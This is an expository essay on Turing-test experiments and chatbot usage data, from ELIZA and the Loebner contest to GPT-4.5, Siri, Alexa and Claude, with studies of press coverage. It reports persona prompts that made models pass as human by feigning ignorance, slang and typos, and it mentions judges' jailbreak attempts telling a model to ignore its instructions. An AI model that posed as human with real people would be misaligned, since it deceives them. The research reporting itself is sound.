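Ten members of the public judged six programs and two people. Two more people were unable to take part because of faulty rented computers. Each judge spent about seven minutes at each terminal, ranked all eight participants from least to most human, and marked where in the ranking the machines ended and the people began. In eight of the 60 judgments of programs, the judge took the program for a person. Five of these errors involved Joseph Weintraub's entry, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Two involved a program of Colby's that discussed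 troubled relationships, and one involved a simulated seven-year-old. The rules may have caused one or two of the errors. Judges knew that at least two participants were human. Because there were exactly two, any judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to label a machine as a person.

Weintraub's program worked much as ELIZA had. Its advantage was the topic, because a whimsical partner is supposed to talk nonsense, which would normally be evidence against a program. No reply could count against it, and the judge could credit it with wit whenever a reply happened to fit. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", since paranoid patients are also known for evasive and disconnected answers, and he considered such an entry unfalsifiable. When he asked Weintraub how a judge might have unmasked the program, Weintraub made two suggestions, both of which the rules forbade. One was to type gibberish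 and see whether the program repeated it later.

The restriction to one topic also protected the programs from the kinds of questions Turing had relied on, though people kept straying from the topic. A judge asked Cynthia Clay, a human participant answering questions on Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". "His brooding," she replied, and went back to Shakespeare. Three judges still marked her as a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about the plays.

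*How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) reports that the programs did considerably worse in 1995, when the organisers dropped the restrictions. Narrow programs would be expected to do worse under free questioning, but all the judges that year also worked in the computer industry, so the contest can't separate the effect of free questioning from that of expert judges.

Hutchens, who entered two programs of his own the following year, describes how Thomas Whalen prepared for the open format. Whalen gave his program the character of a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and worked nights, so he missed prime-time television. The character excused nearly all ignorance of the world, but it didn't help the program understand what the judges said. When the cleaner complained of a bad stomach and a judge asked whether he was "taking pepto", a stomach remedy, the program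 replied that he had never stolen anything.

The contest ended in 2020 without awarding the grand prize. In June 2014, the University of Reading had declared that a program called Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test at a separate event in London by convincing 33% of its judges that it was human. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute gaps in its knowledge to the boy's age and odd sentences to his English.

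The claim that Goostman passed depended on a threshold of 30%. Turing had predicted that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and some later writers treated this forecast as a pass mark. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call that mark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. They prefer 50%, the rate at which judges do no better than guessing, and Goostman fell well short of that.

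### Language models against ELIZA

Language models changed the results, but not immediately. In 2023 a web game called "Human or Not?" gave people two minutes with an unknown partner. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues report in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month, and that they guessed correctly 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. That figure is hard to interpret without a weak program for comparison, since inattentive players would fail to spot any machine.

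Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, included ELIZA in their own tests as a check on the judges. If judges could identify ELIZA as a program but not a newer system, the newer system's success could not be due to careless judges alone. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public website where a judge talked for up to five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program. In the 4,730 games they analysed, judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time and the best version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 20% of the time. That difference is too small to mean anything, but it is remarkable that the scores were so close. Three other versions of GPT-3.5 did worse than ELIZA, at 5% to 14%.

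The versions differed in their prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. GPT-4's rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, compared with 66% for real people. The most successful prompt told the model to be young, sassy and brief, to spell carelessly, and to be bad at maths and unashamed of not knowing things, which meant hiding most of what it could do. The website's software gave more games to versions that were winning, so the 50% comes from 855 games and the 6% from only 18.

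The 2024 experiment was smaller and better controlled. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each person a role in one game. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and humans 67%. The GPT-4 rate was statistically indistinguishable from chance, while judges reliably identified ELIZA as a machine.

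GPT-3.5's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the test measures ability. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between it and GPT-4, though they had predicted that GPT-4 would do better and Bubeck's team had found GPT-4 clearly more capable. In the 2023 games, GPT-3.5 had scored only 14% with an earlier form of the same prompt. The jump to 50% calls for caution, because the 14% comes from only 28 games, and the judges and the release of the model also differed. Still, a score that can change that much between two experiments is a poor measure of how many things a system can do.

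### The three-party experiment

A judge with only one partner can make mistakes by suspecting everyone. In the 2024 experiment, judges mistook a third of the human witnesses for machines. Turing's version with two witnesses removes this problem, because the judge knows that exactly one is human and can compare them directly. It had also been much harder for machines to pass. Older language models had lost more than 90% of their games in earlier three-party tests.

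In May 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In the study, 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers each played eight rounds, half as judge and half as witness. The judge saw conversations with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. A machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge chose it instead of the person.

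Every language model received instructions to convince the judge that it was human, along with recent news and other background that the participants would share. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also had the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A later experiment on Prolific used 15-minute games and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The table combines the results from both groups of participants in the five-minute games.

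| Machine | Length | Games won | Games played | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 185 | 254 | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 139 | 247 | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 47 | 123 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 50 | 141 | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 31 | 133 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 27 | 125 | 21.6% |
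| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 89 | 150 | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 84 | 151 | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 16 | 95 | 16.8% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human significantly more than half the time. The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about local slang and lunch spots on campus, but they too picked the model over their fellow students in 69% of games. Judges still failed to pick out the humans when given three times as long, even though those games had a median of 44 messages.

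The most important comparison for breadth is near the bottom of the five-minute results, where ELIZA won 31 of 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125. The gap is less than two percentage points, which chance could easily produce. GPT-4o can translate, write programs and explain tax law, none of which ELIZA can do with the DOCTOR script. Yet anyone who ranked systems by win rate would conclude that the two were about equally general.

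The persona, a paragraph about slang and shyness, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. It changed how the model sounded, but it can't have doubled the number of tasks the model could do. The score therefore rose without any change in breadth, whereas in the previous comparison it barely differed despite an enormous difference in breadth. GPT-4o's results also suggest that its manner was holding it back, since judges in an earlier two-party test took it for human 77% of the time when it had a persona.

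A high win rate against curious judges is some evidence of conversational range. A partner who can keep up with 15 minutes of whatever a stranger chooses to bring up must have something to say on many everyday subjects, and ELIZA's win rate fell when judges had longer. A low win rate is not evidence of a narrow range, since it may just mean that the system writes like an assistant.

### What the judges asked about

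Most judges did not use the freedom to ask about any subject, which Turing had counted on. In the 2026 study, 61% of the five-minute games included small talk about things like the witness's day or job, and 50% included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. That share was 23% on the public website in 2023 and 13% in 2024, but the participants and the coding of questions changed between studies, so this may not be a real decline.

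Knowledge questions seemed to help in 2024, when judges who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. In 2026 the most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Few people tried either approach, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been more skilful judges in general.

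Judges' reasons for their verdicts followed the same pattern as their questions. Linguistic style was the most common reason, at 27%, and included comments on a typo or on "humanly" language. The flow of the exchange was next, at 23%. Some judges could only say that it felt right.

Not knowing something was among the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human. One judge chose the witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Similar reasoning had led judges to mistake Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew so much, but it is sound when the machine is a language model. The problem for a machine in 1950 was to show as much knowledge as a person, whereas a language model has to avoid showing more, so a judge who does ask about many subjects may identify it because it knows too many of them.

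Many of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human explained that it had been sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. They had a fairly accurate picture of modern chatbots as polite and helpful, and ELIZA seemed too uncooperative to be one, so their votes were not signs of gullibility. Weizenbaum had described a different reaction, in which people credited the program with understanding.

### Other languages, voices and groups

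All these tests took place in English with mostly American participants. Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a model to fail among Finns, because Finnish is scarcer in training data and its everyday spoken form differs markedly from the written standard. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), they had 36 people each question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes. In the end, 17 judges were right about which was which, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

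The result met the pass criterion the researchers had registered in advance. But the sample was small, and judges who could spot the model six times in ten might well have produced the same result. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer to match, which removed length as a clue.

The assumption that colloquial Finnish was a sign of a human writer misled judges most in this experiment. Sixteen judges relied on it, in 23 rounds of questioning, and were right in only 2. The model usually wrote the more colloquial answer. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories and personal tastes, or tried to exploit the known limits of language models.

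A much larger experiment, without conversation, supports the general point about judges' theories. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who can't tell two texts apart are missing a difference or have none to find. They showed each of 3,824 people two answers to a question about a short story involving a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding. A person wrote one answer, and GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote the other. All the answers were correct, so mistakes could not reveal which was which.

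A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could tell human answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time and from GPT-5's about 92% of the time. The differences were still there, but people made less use of them. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 1.10 at picking out the human answer against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same task. Many people still assumed that the longer answer was the machine's, which was a good rule for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5. A perfect pass would therefore not establish that a machine's conversation was the same as a person's, because the judges might be relying on clues that worked only for earlier models.

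A chatbot that passes a Turing test in one medium can fail in another. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken Turing test in which no system convinced listeners that it was human more than 38% of the time. Human speakers convinced them 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, while GPT-4o did so 26% of the time in English. An artificial voice may reveal a machine no matter how many subjects it can discuss.

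In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions from social media with simulated ones and identified the real ones 61% of the time. They found it harder to spot simulations by Llama 3, an open model from Meta, than those by GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was generally the stronger system. The researchers suspect that Meta had trained Llama on social media conversations. If so, Llama did better because of specialised training in the kind of conversation being tested, rather than because it was more general.

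### Humanlikeness and coaching

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that machines now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so raw intelligence no longer separates the two. The evidence from the judges' questions and the persona supports Jones and Bergen's interpretation well.

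Like Bubeck's team, they value the freedom to follow up on a weak answer, and they still defend the test as a supplement to fixed sets of questions. They also reject the complaint that the models won by superficial tricks. Bad spelling might make a machine seem plausible, but in a three-party game it has to seem more human than an actual person at least half the time. This is a fair defence of the result as a measure of imitation, but it doesn't restore the link between passing the test and having broad abilities, because the person the machine is compared with is also just making small talk.

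The philosopher Ned Block, another referee at the 1991 contest, objected to the Turing test itself because it relies on fooling people. Gonçalves replies that such critics have the wrong test in mind. He reads Turing's game as mainly a thought experiment, one that excluded machines engineered to pass. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside. PARRY, the whimsical program and Goostman would all break that rule.

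Language models learned to use language from examples, much as Turing hoped machines would, and Gonçalves accepts that they have passed. But Turing also expected a machine to pick up human fallibility as it learned, "without special 'coaching'", and a persona prompt that asks for slang and ignorance looks like coaching. Without such a prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 28% of its games against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a model with none would admit to being an AI. They concede that the models' failure without detailed guidance is significant. Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take".

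The Finnish experiment weakens that last claim. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to a language model and asked it to propose a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The proposed prompt told the imitator to seem ordinary instead of intelligent or helpful, to forget details, and to avoid lists and balanced arguments. ChatGPT 5.2 used this prompt in all the games. Working out what makes a person seem human is a different task from chatting like one, and a model that can do both has shown a little more breadth than the judges' verdicts measure.

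## What people asked these systems to do

People who ask a voice assistant for a timer want the timer, unlike judges in a Turing test, who are trying to identify the machine. Their requests can still show what they think the system can do, even if they never say so, because people tend to stop asking for things they believe it can't do. Someone who has owned a voice assistant for a year and uses it only for music and the weather has probably decided that it is good for little else.

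### How a voice assistant handled a request

The first versions of Siri and Alexa followed roughly the same steps. A speech recogniser turned the sound into text. A classifier then matched the text to one of a fixed list of "intents", the kinds of request the developers had provided for, such as setting an alarm or playing a song. Each intent had "slots", or blanks, for details like the time or the singer's name, and the program tried to fill them from the sentence. It then ran the function the developers had written for that intent and read out a short reply.

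An assistant handles "Wake me at seven tomorrow" easily. The classifier picks the alarm intent, "seven" fills the time slot, and "tomorrow" fills the date slot. If the speaker had left out the time, the assistant would have asked for it. The result is the same as if the person had set the alarm by hand.

"Wake me an hour before my first meeting" sounds hardly any harder, but the assistant can't do it unless a developer has written a way to look up the meeting time, subtract an hour and set the alarm. It may well have separate functions for reading the calendar and setting alarms, but it can't combine them on its own. It might pick the alarm intent because of the words "wake me", find no clock time and ask for one. When no intent matches well enough, the program uses a fallback, usually an apology or a web search.

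These assistants handled varied wording much better than varied tasks. According to 9to5Google, Google counted 5,000 different ways people had asked its Assistant to set an alarm. A program that handles all of them is impressive, but it is still performing one task. Someone who heard an assistant understand a mumbled, roundabout request could easily conclude that it could do many other things.

Amazon let outside companies add functions to Alexa, called skills, and by 2018 there were about 40,000, according to Dashbot's *How consumers really use Alexa and Google Home voice assistants* (2018). By Goertzel's criterion this didn't make Alexa general, since somebody had to program each skill. Skills also made little difference to owners who had never heard of them, and many of the people Dashbot surveyed did not know the term.

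### How users' expectations shrank

Luger and Sellen, in *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), interviewed 14 people, mostly in Britain, who considered themselves regular users of an assistant. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now (an earlier Google assistant), and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two used both Siri and Google Now. The interviews took place between November 2014 and February 2015.

All but one of the 14 users started by playing with the assistant, for example by asking it for jokes, and then tried something useful. If it failed at an important task several times, usually between two and six, they made up their minds about it. Sarah, a magazine editor, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt at first, "and then I thought no, you're always going to be rubbish". Allan, a PhD student, tried several times to book cinema tickets through Siri, gave up, and from then on made only requests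 that he expected to work. People most often kept using the assistants to check the weather and set reminders.

People learned Siri's limits partly from its fallback, a web search. When Allan asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, Siri would offer to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Everyone in the study saw a screen of search results as a failure, not least because most of them used the assistant when their hands were busy. ELIZA's "Please go on" had hidden the same kind of failure, but Siri's users often noticed it after one question.

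But people sometimes used only a few commands for reasons other than the assistant's narrow range. The interviewees' most frequent complaint was that the assistant misheard them, and four of the five women said that it could not reliably recognise their voices. If Siri can't make out what someone is saying, it can't help them with any task, however many functions it has. Siri could also place phone calls, but several people refused to let it try because they would be embarrassed if it rang the wrong person.

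Failures didn't show people what their assistant could still do, either. Half of them said outright that they didn't know. Some of these assumed that it could do very little, while Dan, a consultant, found the possibilities so broad that "I just feel lost". Graham, another consultant, taught Siri who his parents were and where they lived, so that it could remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house. Because he had put in this work, the same software could do more for him than for Sarah.

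Luger and Sellen suspect that Siri's jokes were part of the reason people expected too much of it. Denise, an account manager, was surprised that Siri had trouble with her requests when "she nailed the jokes". Jokes written in advance at Apple made Siri seem socially clever, and people without much technical knowledge expected it to be similarly clever at other tasks. Users of Google Now, which had less of a personality, thought of it as a voice-operated search engine and had more accurate expectations. There were only five such users, so this is only a hint that people judged how general an assistant was by how humanlike it seemed.

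### What the speaker logs recorded

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. Tawfiq Ammari, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo avoided this problem by collecting smart speakers' logs of every command. According to Mozilla's summary of the study, they collected 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa users, recorded between 2015 and 2017, and 65,499 from 88 Google Home users, recorded in 2016 and 2017. People gave around 20 commands a day on the days they used their speakers.

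People used both speakers for the same three largest categories of command: playing music, searching for information and controlling devices in the home. Music was the largest on Alexa, and search was the largest on Google Home. Device control, which mostly meant turning lights on and off, made up about 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands. Jokes, weather, timers and alarms made up much of the rest. One interviewee, Brad, complained that the speaker in his kitchen didn't respond properly to "turn the light off". He had to say "turn the kitchen light off", although he was in the kitchen too.

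Frank Bentley and colleagues had already published an analysis of the same 65,499 Google Home commands in 2018, so the two studies are not independent evidence about that device. They looked at change over time and found that households' commands grew longer in some areas as people tried new phrasings, but people seldom explored new topics. People settled early on what the speaker was for and then got better at asking for it, which fits the interviews well.

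Surveys of owners had similar results. Voicebot's *Smart speaker owners agree that questions music and weather are killer apps* (2019) reports that more than 80% of American owners had tried each of three uses: asking questions, streaming music and checking the weather. About two-thirds asked questions and streamed music at least once a month, and nearly 40% did so daily.

"Search" is the one category that could hide much variety. Ammari's participants converted units while they cooked, settled trivia with friends and looked up who sang a song. The subjects varied widely, since a person could ask about any country or singer, but the task was nearly always to find a short fact and read it out. People could use search this way without believing that the speaker could compare two mortgages or explain why a recipe had failed.

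### Twenty minutes of conversation

Amazon knew that Alexa was poor at conversation. In 2016 it launched the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built "socialbots" that were supposed to talk coherently and engagingly about popular subjects for 20 minutes. Alexa owners could say "let's chat" to talk to one of the socialbots, then rate it afterwards. These users were at home and had their own interests, so the builders had far less control over the subject than Weizenbaum or the early Loebner contestants had.

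The University of Washington's Sounding Board won the first contest in 2017. Its conversations in the final averaged ten minutes and 22 seconds, and it scored 3.17 out of 5. The next year's winner, from the University of California, Davis, also averaged about ten minutes. Both averages were about half the 20-minute target.

The length of a chat is only a rough measure of a chatbot's range. Sounding Board relied heavily on news, facts and other material that its makers had collected from the web, and it could steer the conversation towards subjects it had material on. A ten-minute conversation of this kind is a real advance on reading out the weather, but it doesn't mean that the socialbot could have written a letter or planned a trip. An owner who stopped after three minutes may also have done so for reasons unrelated to the socialbot.

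### What people ask language models

Developers of a language model don't have to write a function for each kind of request, so people can try anything they can put into words. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, together with the Harvard economist David Deming, studied how consumers used ChatGPT up to mid-2025. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, they used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations, without reading the messages themselves. About three-quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. In a second classification, 49% of messages were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (requests for the model to produce something or carry out a task), and 11% were "expressing" (personal reflection and play).

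Three categories dominate ChatGPT use too, but they cover more varied tasks than the ones for smart speakers. Practical guidance was the largest of seven categories, at 28.3% of chats, and The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* lists how-to advice, help with schoolwork and exercise tips under that heading. Tutoring alone made up about 10% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Teaching someone chemistry and designing a week of workouts may be filed together, but they differ far more than turning off a lamp and dimming it.

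Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with the company's Claude models more finely, by more than 30 kinds of output. Explanations were the most common kind, at only 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a version of Claude that carries out longer tasks.

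Anthropic also matches conversations to O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on the Claude website in February, down from 24% three months earlier. Nearly all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so the drop came more from a change in the mix of users than from new kinds of request. Programmers had moved some of their work to other Anthropic products, some students were on holiday, and many casual newcomers had arrived with questions about sport and home repairs.

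Experience seems to have had the opposite effect from the one it had with Siri. Luger and Sellen's interviewees had learned from experience to ask for less, but people who had signed up at least six months earlier spread their requests slightly more widely than newer users. The top ten tasks made up 20.7% of their use, against 22.2% for newer users. They were also about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task.

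This contrast is tentative, because the gap in concentration is small and Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Anthropic also notes that the data leave out people who tried Claude a year ago and gave up, so those who remain may have been keener or more skilful from the start. However, Luger and Sellen also recruited only regular users, and those users had still cut back to a few commands.

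Requests can also change quickly when a system gains an ability. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by the second quarter, messages that involved making, analysing or finding images and other media had reached 7.8% of the total and were the fastest-growing use. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT by then. They were more than twice as likely to ask it to produce something at work as outside work, where questions still predominated.

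### Assistants rebuilt on language models

Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around language models as Alexa+. An account of its October 2026 launch in Japan, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), describes a demonstration in which the presenter asked which July weekends were free, decided to go hiking, asked what to bring, and had Alexa+ add the second of several rain jackets to a shopping cart. Each request relied on the ones before it, which Siri had failed to handle when Allan asked about tomorrow's weather. But Amazon staged the demonstration, and the presenter naturally asked for things she knew would work.

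Figures from the same event show how people in Japan had used the older Alexa. In the previous year, it had carried out more than 2.6 billion actions on home devices, such as lights and air conditioners, and played over 520 million hours of music. Nearly ten years after Alexa arrived in Japan, Amazon was still measuring its success by these uses, and it gave no comparable figure for more ambitious ones.

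There is little evidence yet on whether Alexa+ has changed people's habits. *Un año de Alexa en España* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Amazon's review of the year in Spain, where Alexa+ also arrived in 2026, highlighted users' curiosity about the ages of Shakira and Cristiano Ronaldo. Alexa could have answered those questions ten years ago. Companies pick amusing examples for such reviews, though, so such questions may be a tiny part of what people ask. Someone who spent years learning to say "kitchen light off" may well keep talking that way to a system that no longer requires it.

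### Other reasons people ask, or don't

Sometimes a change in requests reflects what people need that day, rather than a change in what the system can do. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, conversations with Claude about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Two days later they had dropped sharply. Similarly, the share of ChatGPT messages about work fell from about 47% to 27% in the year to June 2025, as Gizmodo reports, but work use was still growing; personal use was growing faster.

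Usage also varies by product. Computer programming made up just 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study, while tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website in February 2026. The dates and methods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from who uses which product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its consumer figures leave out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and so probably understate technical use. Judging ChatGPT's range from those messages alone would seriously underestimate its programming ability.

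Anthropic's June report shows even more clearly that how much people delegate depends partly on the product they use. When people used Claude to produce a blog post or article in the ordinary chat window or Cowork, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent that programmers direct from their own computers, the median session for the same kind of output had a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often chose the most capable model, but they still handed over more decisions when Anthropic compared sessions using the same model.

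Price and reluctance to grant access also limit what people ask an assistant to do. Alexa+ is free for Amazon Prime members (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*), but in Japan everyone else will pay 3,000 yen a month after an introductory period. Many people who never ask it to book a restaurant won't have considered whether it could, while others may be sure that it could but not want to give it access to their calendar or credit card.

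Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to records of what they did, to compare their use of Claude with their beliefs about AI. People tended to say that AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had seen Claude doing in their occupations. This may be partly because no one person does every task in an occupation, and because the survey reached heavier users. Still, the gap suggests that records of requests understate how broad people think a system is. People who handed over whole tasks more often also rated AI's abilities higher. They may have learned what AI could do by delegating, or they may have delegated because they already thought it capable.

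Outside researchers can't easily study what people ask chatbots to do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often address questions the companies chose themselves. Public collections of conversations over-represent casual use. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups designed studies of how people use Claude, but Anthropic still collected the data for them.

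Even complete records would leave open whether the system did what people asked. Anthropic (2026) therefore began measuring success separately from the type of task in its January report, though it did so by asking Claude about the transcripts. Many failures were still visible in the speaker logs, where about 11% of the Alexa entries and 17% of the Google Home entries were commands the device had not understood or speech it had mistaken for a command.

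A language model rarely refuses a request because it isn't on a list of supported tasks, so its users get less of the feedback that led Siri's users to give up. Continued use is therefore weaker evidence of ability for ChatGPT than it was for Alexa. Brad knew at once that his request had failed, because the kitchen light was still on. Someone who gets a fluent but wrong explanation of a tax rule may not notice the error, and may come back the next day with another question.

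## How journalists described each generation

Many people read about a chatbot before they use one, and some only ever read about it, so news stories help to form the public's expectations. Newspaper archives also preserve what reporters wrote before anyone knew how a system would turn out. Researchers have analysed thousands of these stories, but they have mostly measured whether the coverage was hopeful or worried, or how often it described machines in human terms. Neither measure shows whether reporters thought a system was narrow or general, since a reporter can be enthusiastic about a machine that only plays chess.

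Commentators often complain that the press swings between hype and dismissal. Writing about the first Loebner contest, Shieber accused the press of "alternately raising and dashing expectations". More recently, an interviewer for Columbia Journalism Review described prominent journalists' warnings that AGI was coming as the latest "pendulum swing" of the hype cycle.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

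For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it raised.

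The amount of AI coverage in the Times fell with the "AI winter" that began in 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The tone was much steadier, with roughly two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one over the whole period, so the Times seems to have responded to disappointment with AI mostly by writing less about it.

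Dismissal is clearer in one specific concern, that AI was not making enough progress. This concern was most common in 1988, when an article blamed the industry's setbacks on its "failure to live up to its promises" of machines that could recognise objects or reason like a human. It became rarer afterwards, and many of the recent articles that raised it referred to earlier disappointments.

These measurements are fairly rough. The workers agreed 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

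The counts for the years before 1986 come only from short summaries of articles. Forty summaries mentioned AI between 1956 and 1986, the first in 1977, eleven years after ELIZA. The Times may have written about ELIZA without using the term, or used it in an article but not in the summary, but AI was clearly not yet a regular subject. Robots appeared in 247 summaries, mostly about missiles in the 1950s and about space in the 1960s and 1970s.

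### Describing machines in human terms

Cheng and colleagues developed a way to measure humanlike language without a list of words to look for. They take a sentence such as "the system must decide whether to admit the job", hide "the system", and have a language model estimate how likely different words are to fill the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a human pronoun, such as "she", and that of a non-human one, such as "it". A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely.

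*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly writing about technology described it in humanlike terms. It compared the abstracts of about 602,000 papers in computer science and statistics with 13,719 news headlines, including their opening lines, from articles that cited those papers. The headlines described technology in more humanlike terms than the abstracts did, even when the comparison included only papers that the press had covered. Between 2007 and 2023, such descriptions increased in the abstracts but showed no significant rise in the headlines. A follow-up, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), found at least one sentence with a humanlike description in 34% of abstracts in January 2023 and 40% in December 2024.

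Humanlike wording is a poor guide to whether a writer thinks a system is general. "Beat" was one of the verbs most typical of news sentences that scored high for such wording, but a program can beat people at just one game. Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples include the claim that large language models "don't actually think". The news sample leaves out stories that cite no research paper, so it probably excludes most coverage of product launches like Siri's.

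In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. The researchers used software to identify the role that AI played in each sentence, for example as a speaker, a thinker or a tool.

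The number of sentences in which journalists described AI as thinking or communicating rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. These counts include phrases like "the AI can learn", which may just be technical vocabulary, and leave out pronouns and human names, which can also make AI seem human.

Language models in particular attracted more of this wording, though less than critics often suggest. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) draws on 18,032 articles from 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Of the 1,631 that focused on language models, 45.5% presented the technology as doing things on its own, but only 8.8% explicitly described it as having a mind, and none described it as having feelings. The rate differed between outlets but not significantly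 between regions. Some of the mental language was hostile, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters".

### Worry, and where it comes from

Coverage became more fearful after ChatGPT's release. In a study by Ryazanov and colleagues, two annotators each read 400 sentences that contained language about danger, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Part of the increase came from sentences about particular uses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sample. Unlike a warning about fake emails, a warning about "AI risks" with no further detail leaves readers to imagine a technology that could do harm almost anywhere.

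The tone of an article about AI may reflect a news outlet's usual tone more than the technology itself. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to classify the tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But the North American articles about AI were less negative than the region's comparison articles, which mentioned AI only in passing or not at all and of which 41% were negative.

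North American stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to five points once Piper and Pearman allowed for those stories' generally gloomier tone. They also used the models to extract the lessons, and the two models' lists of the most common keywords agreed only moderately.

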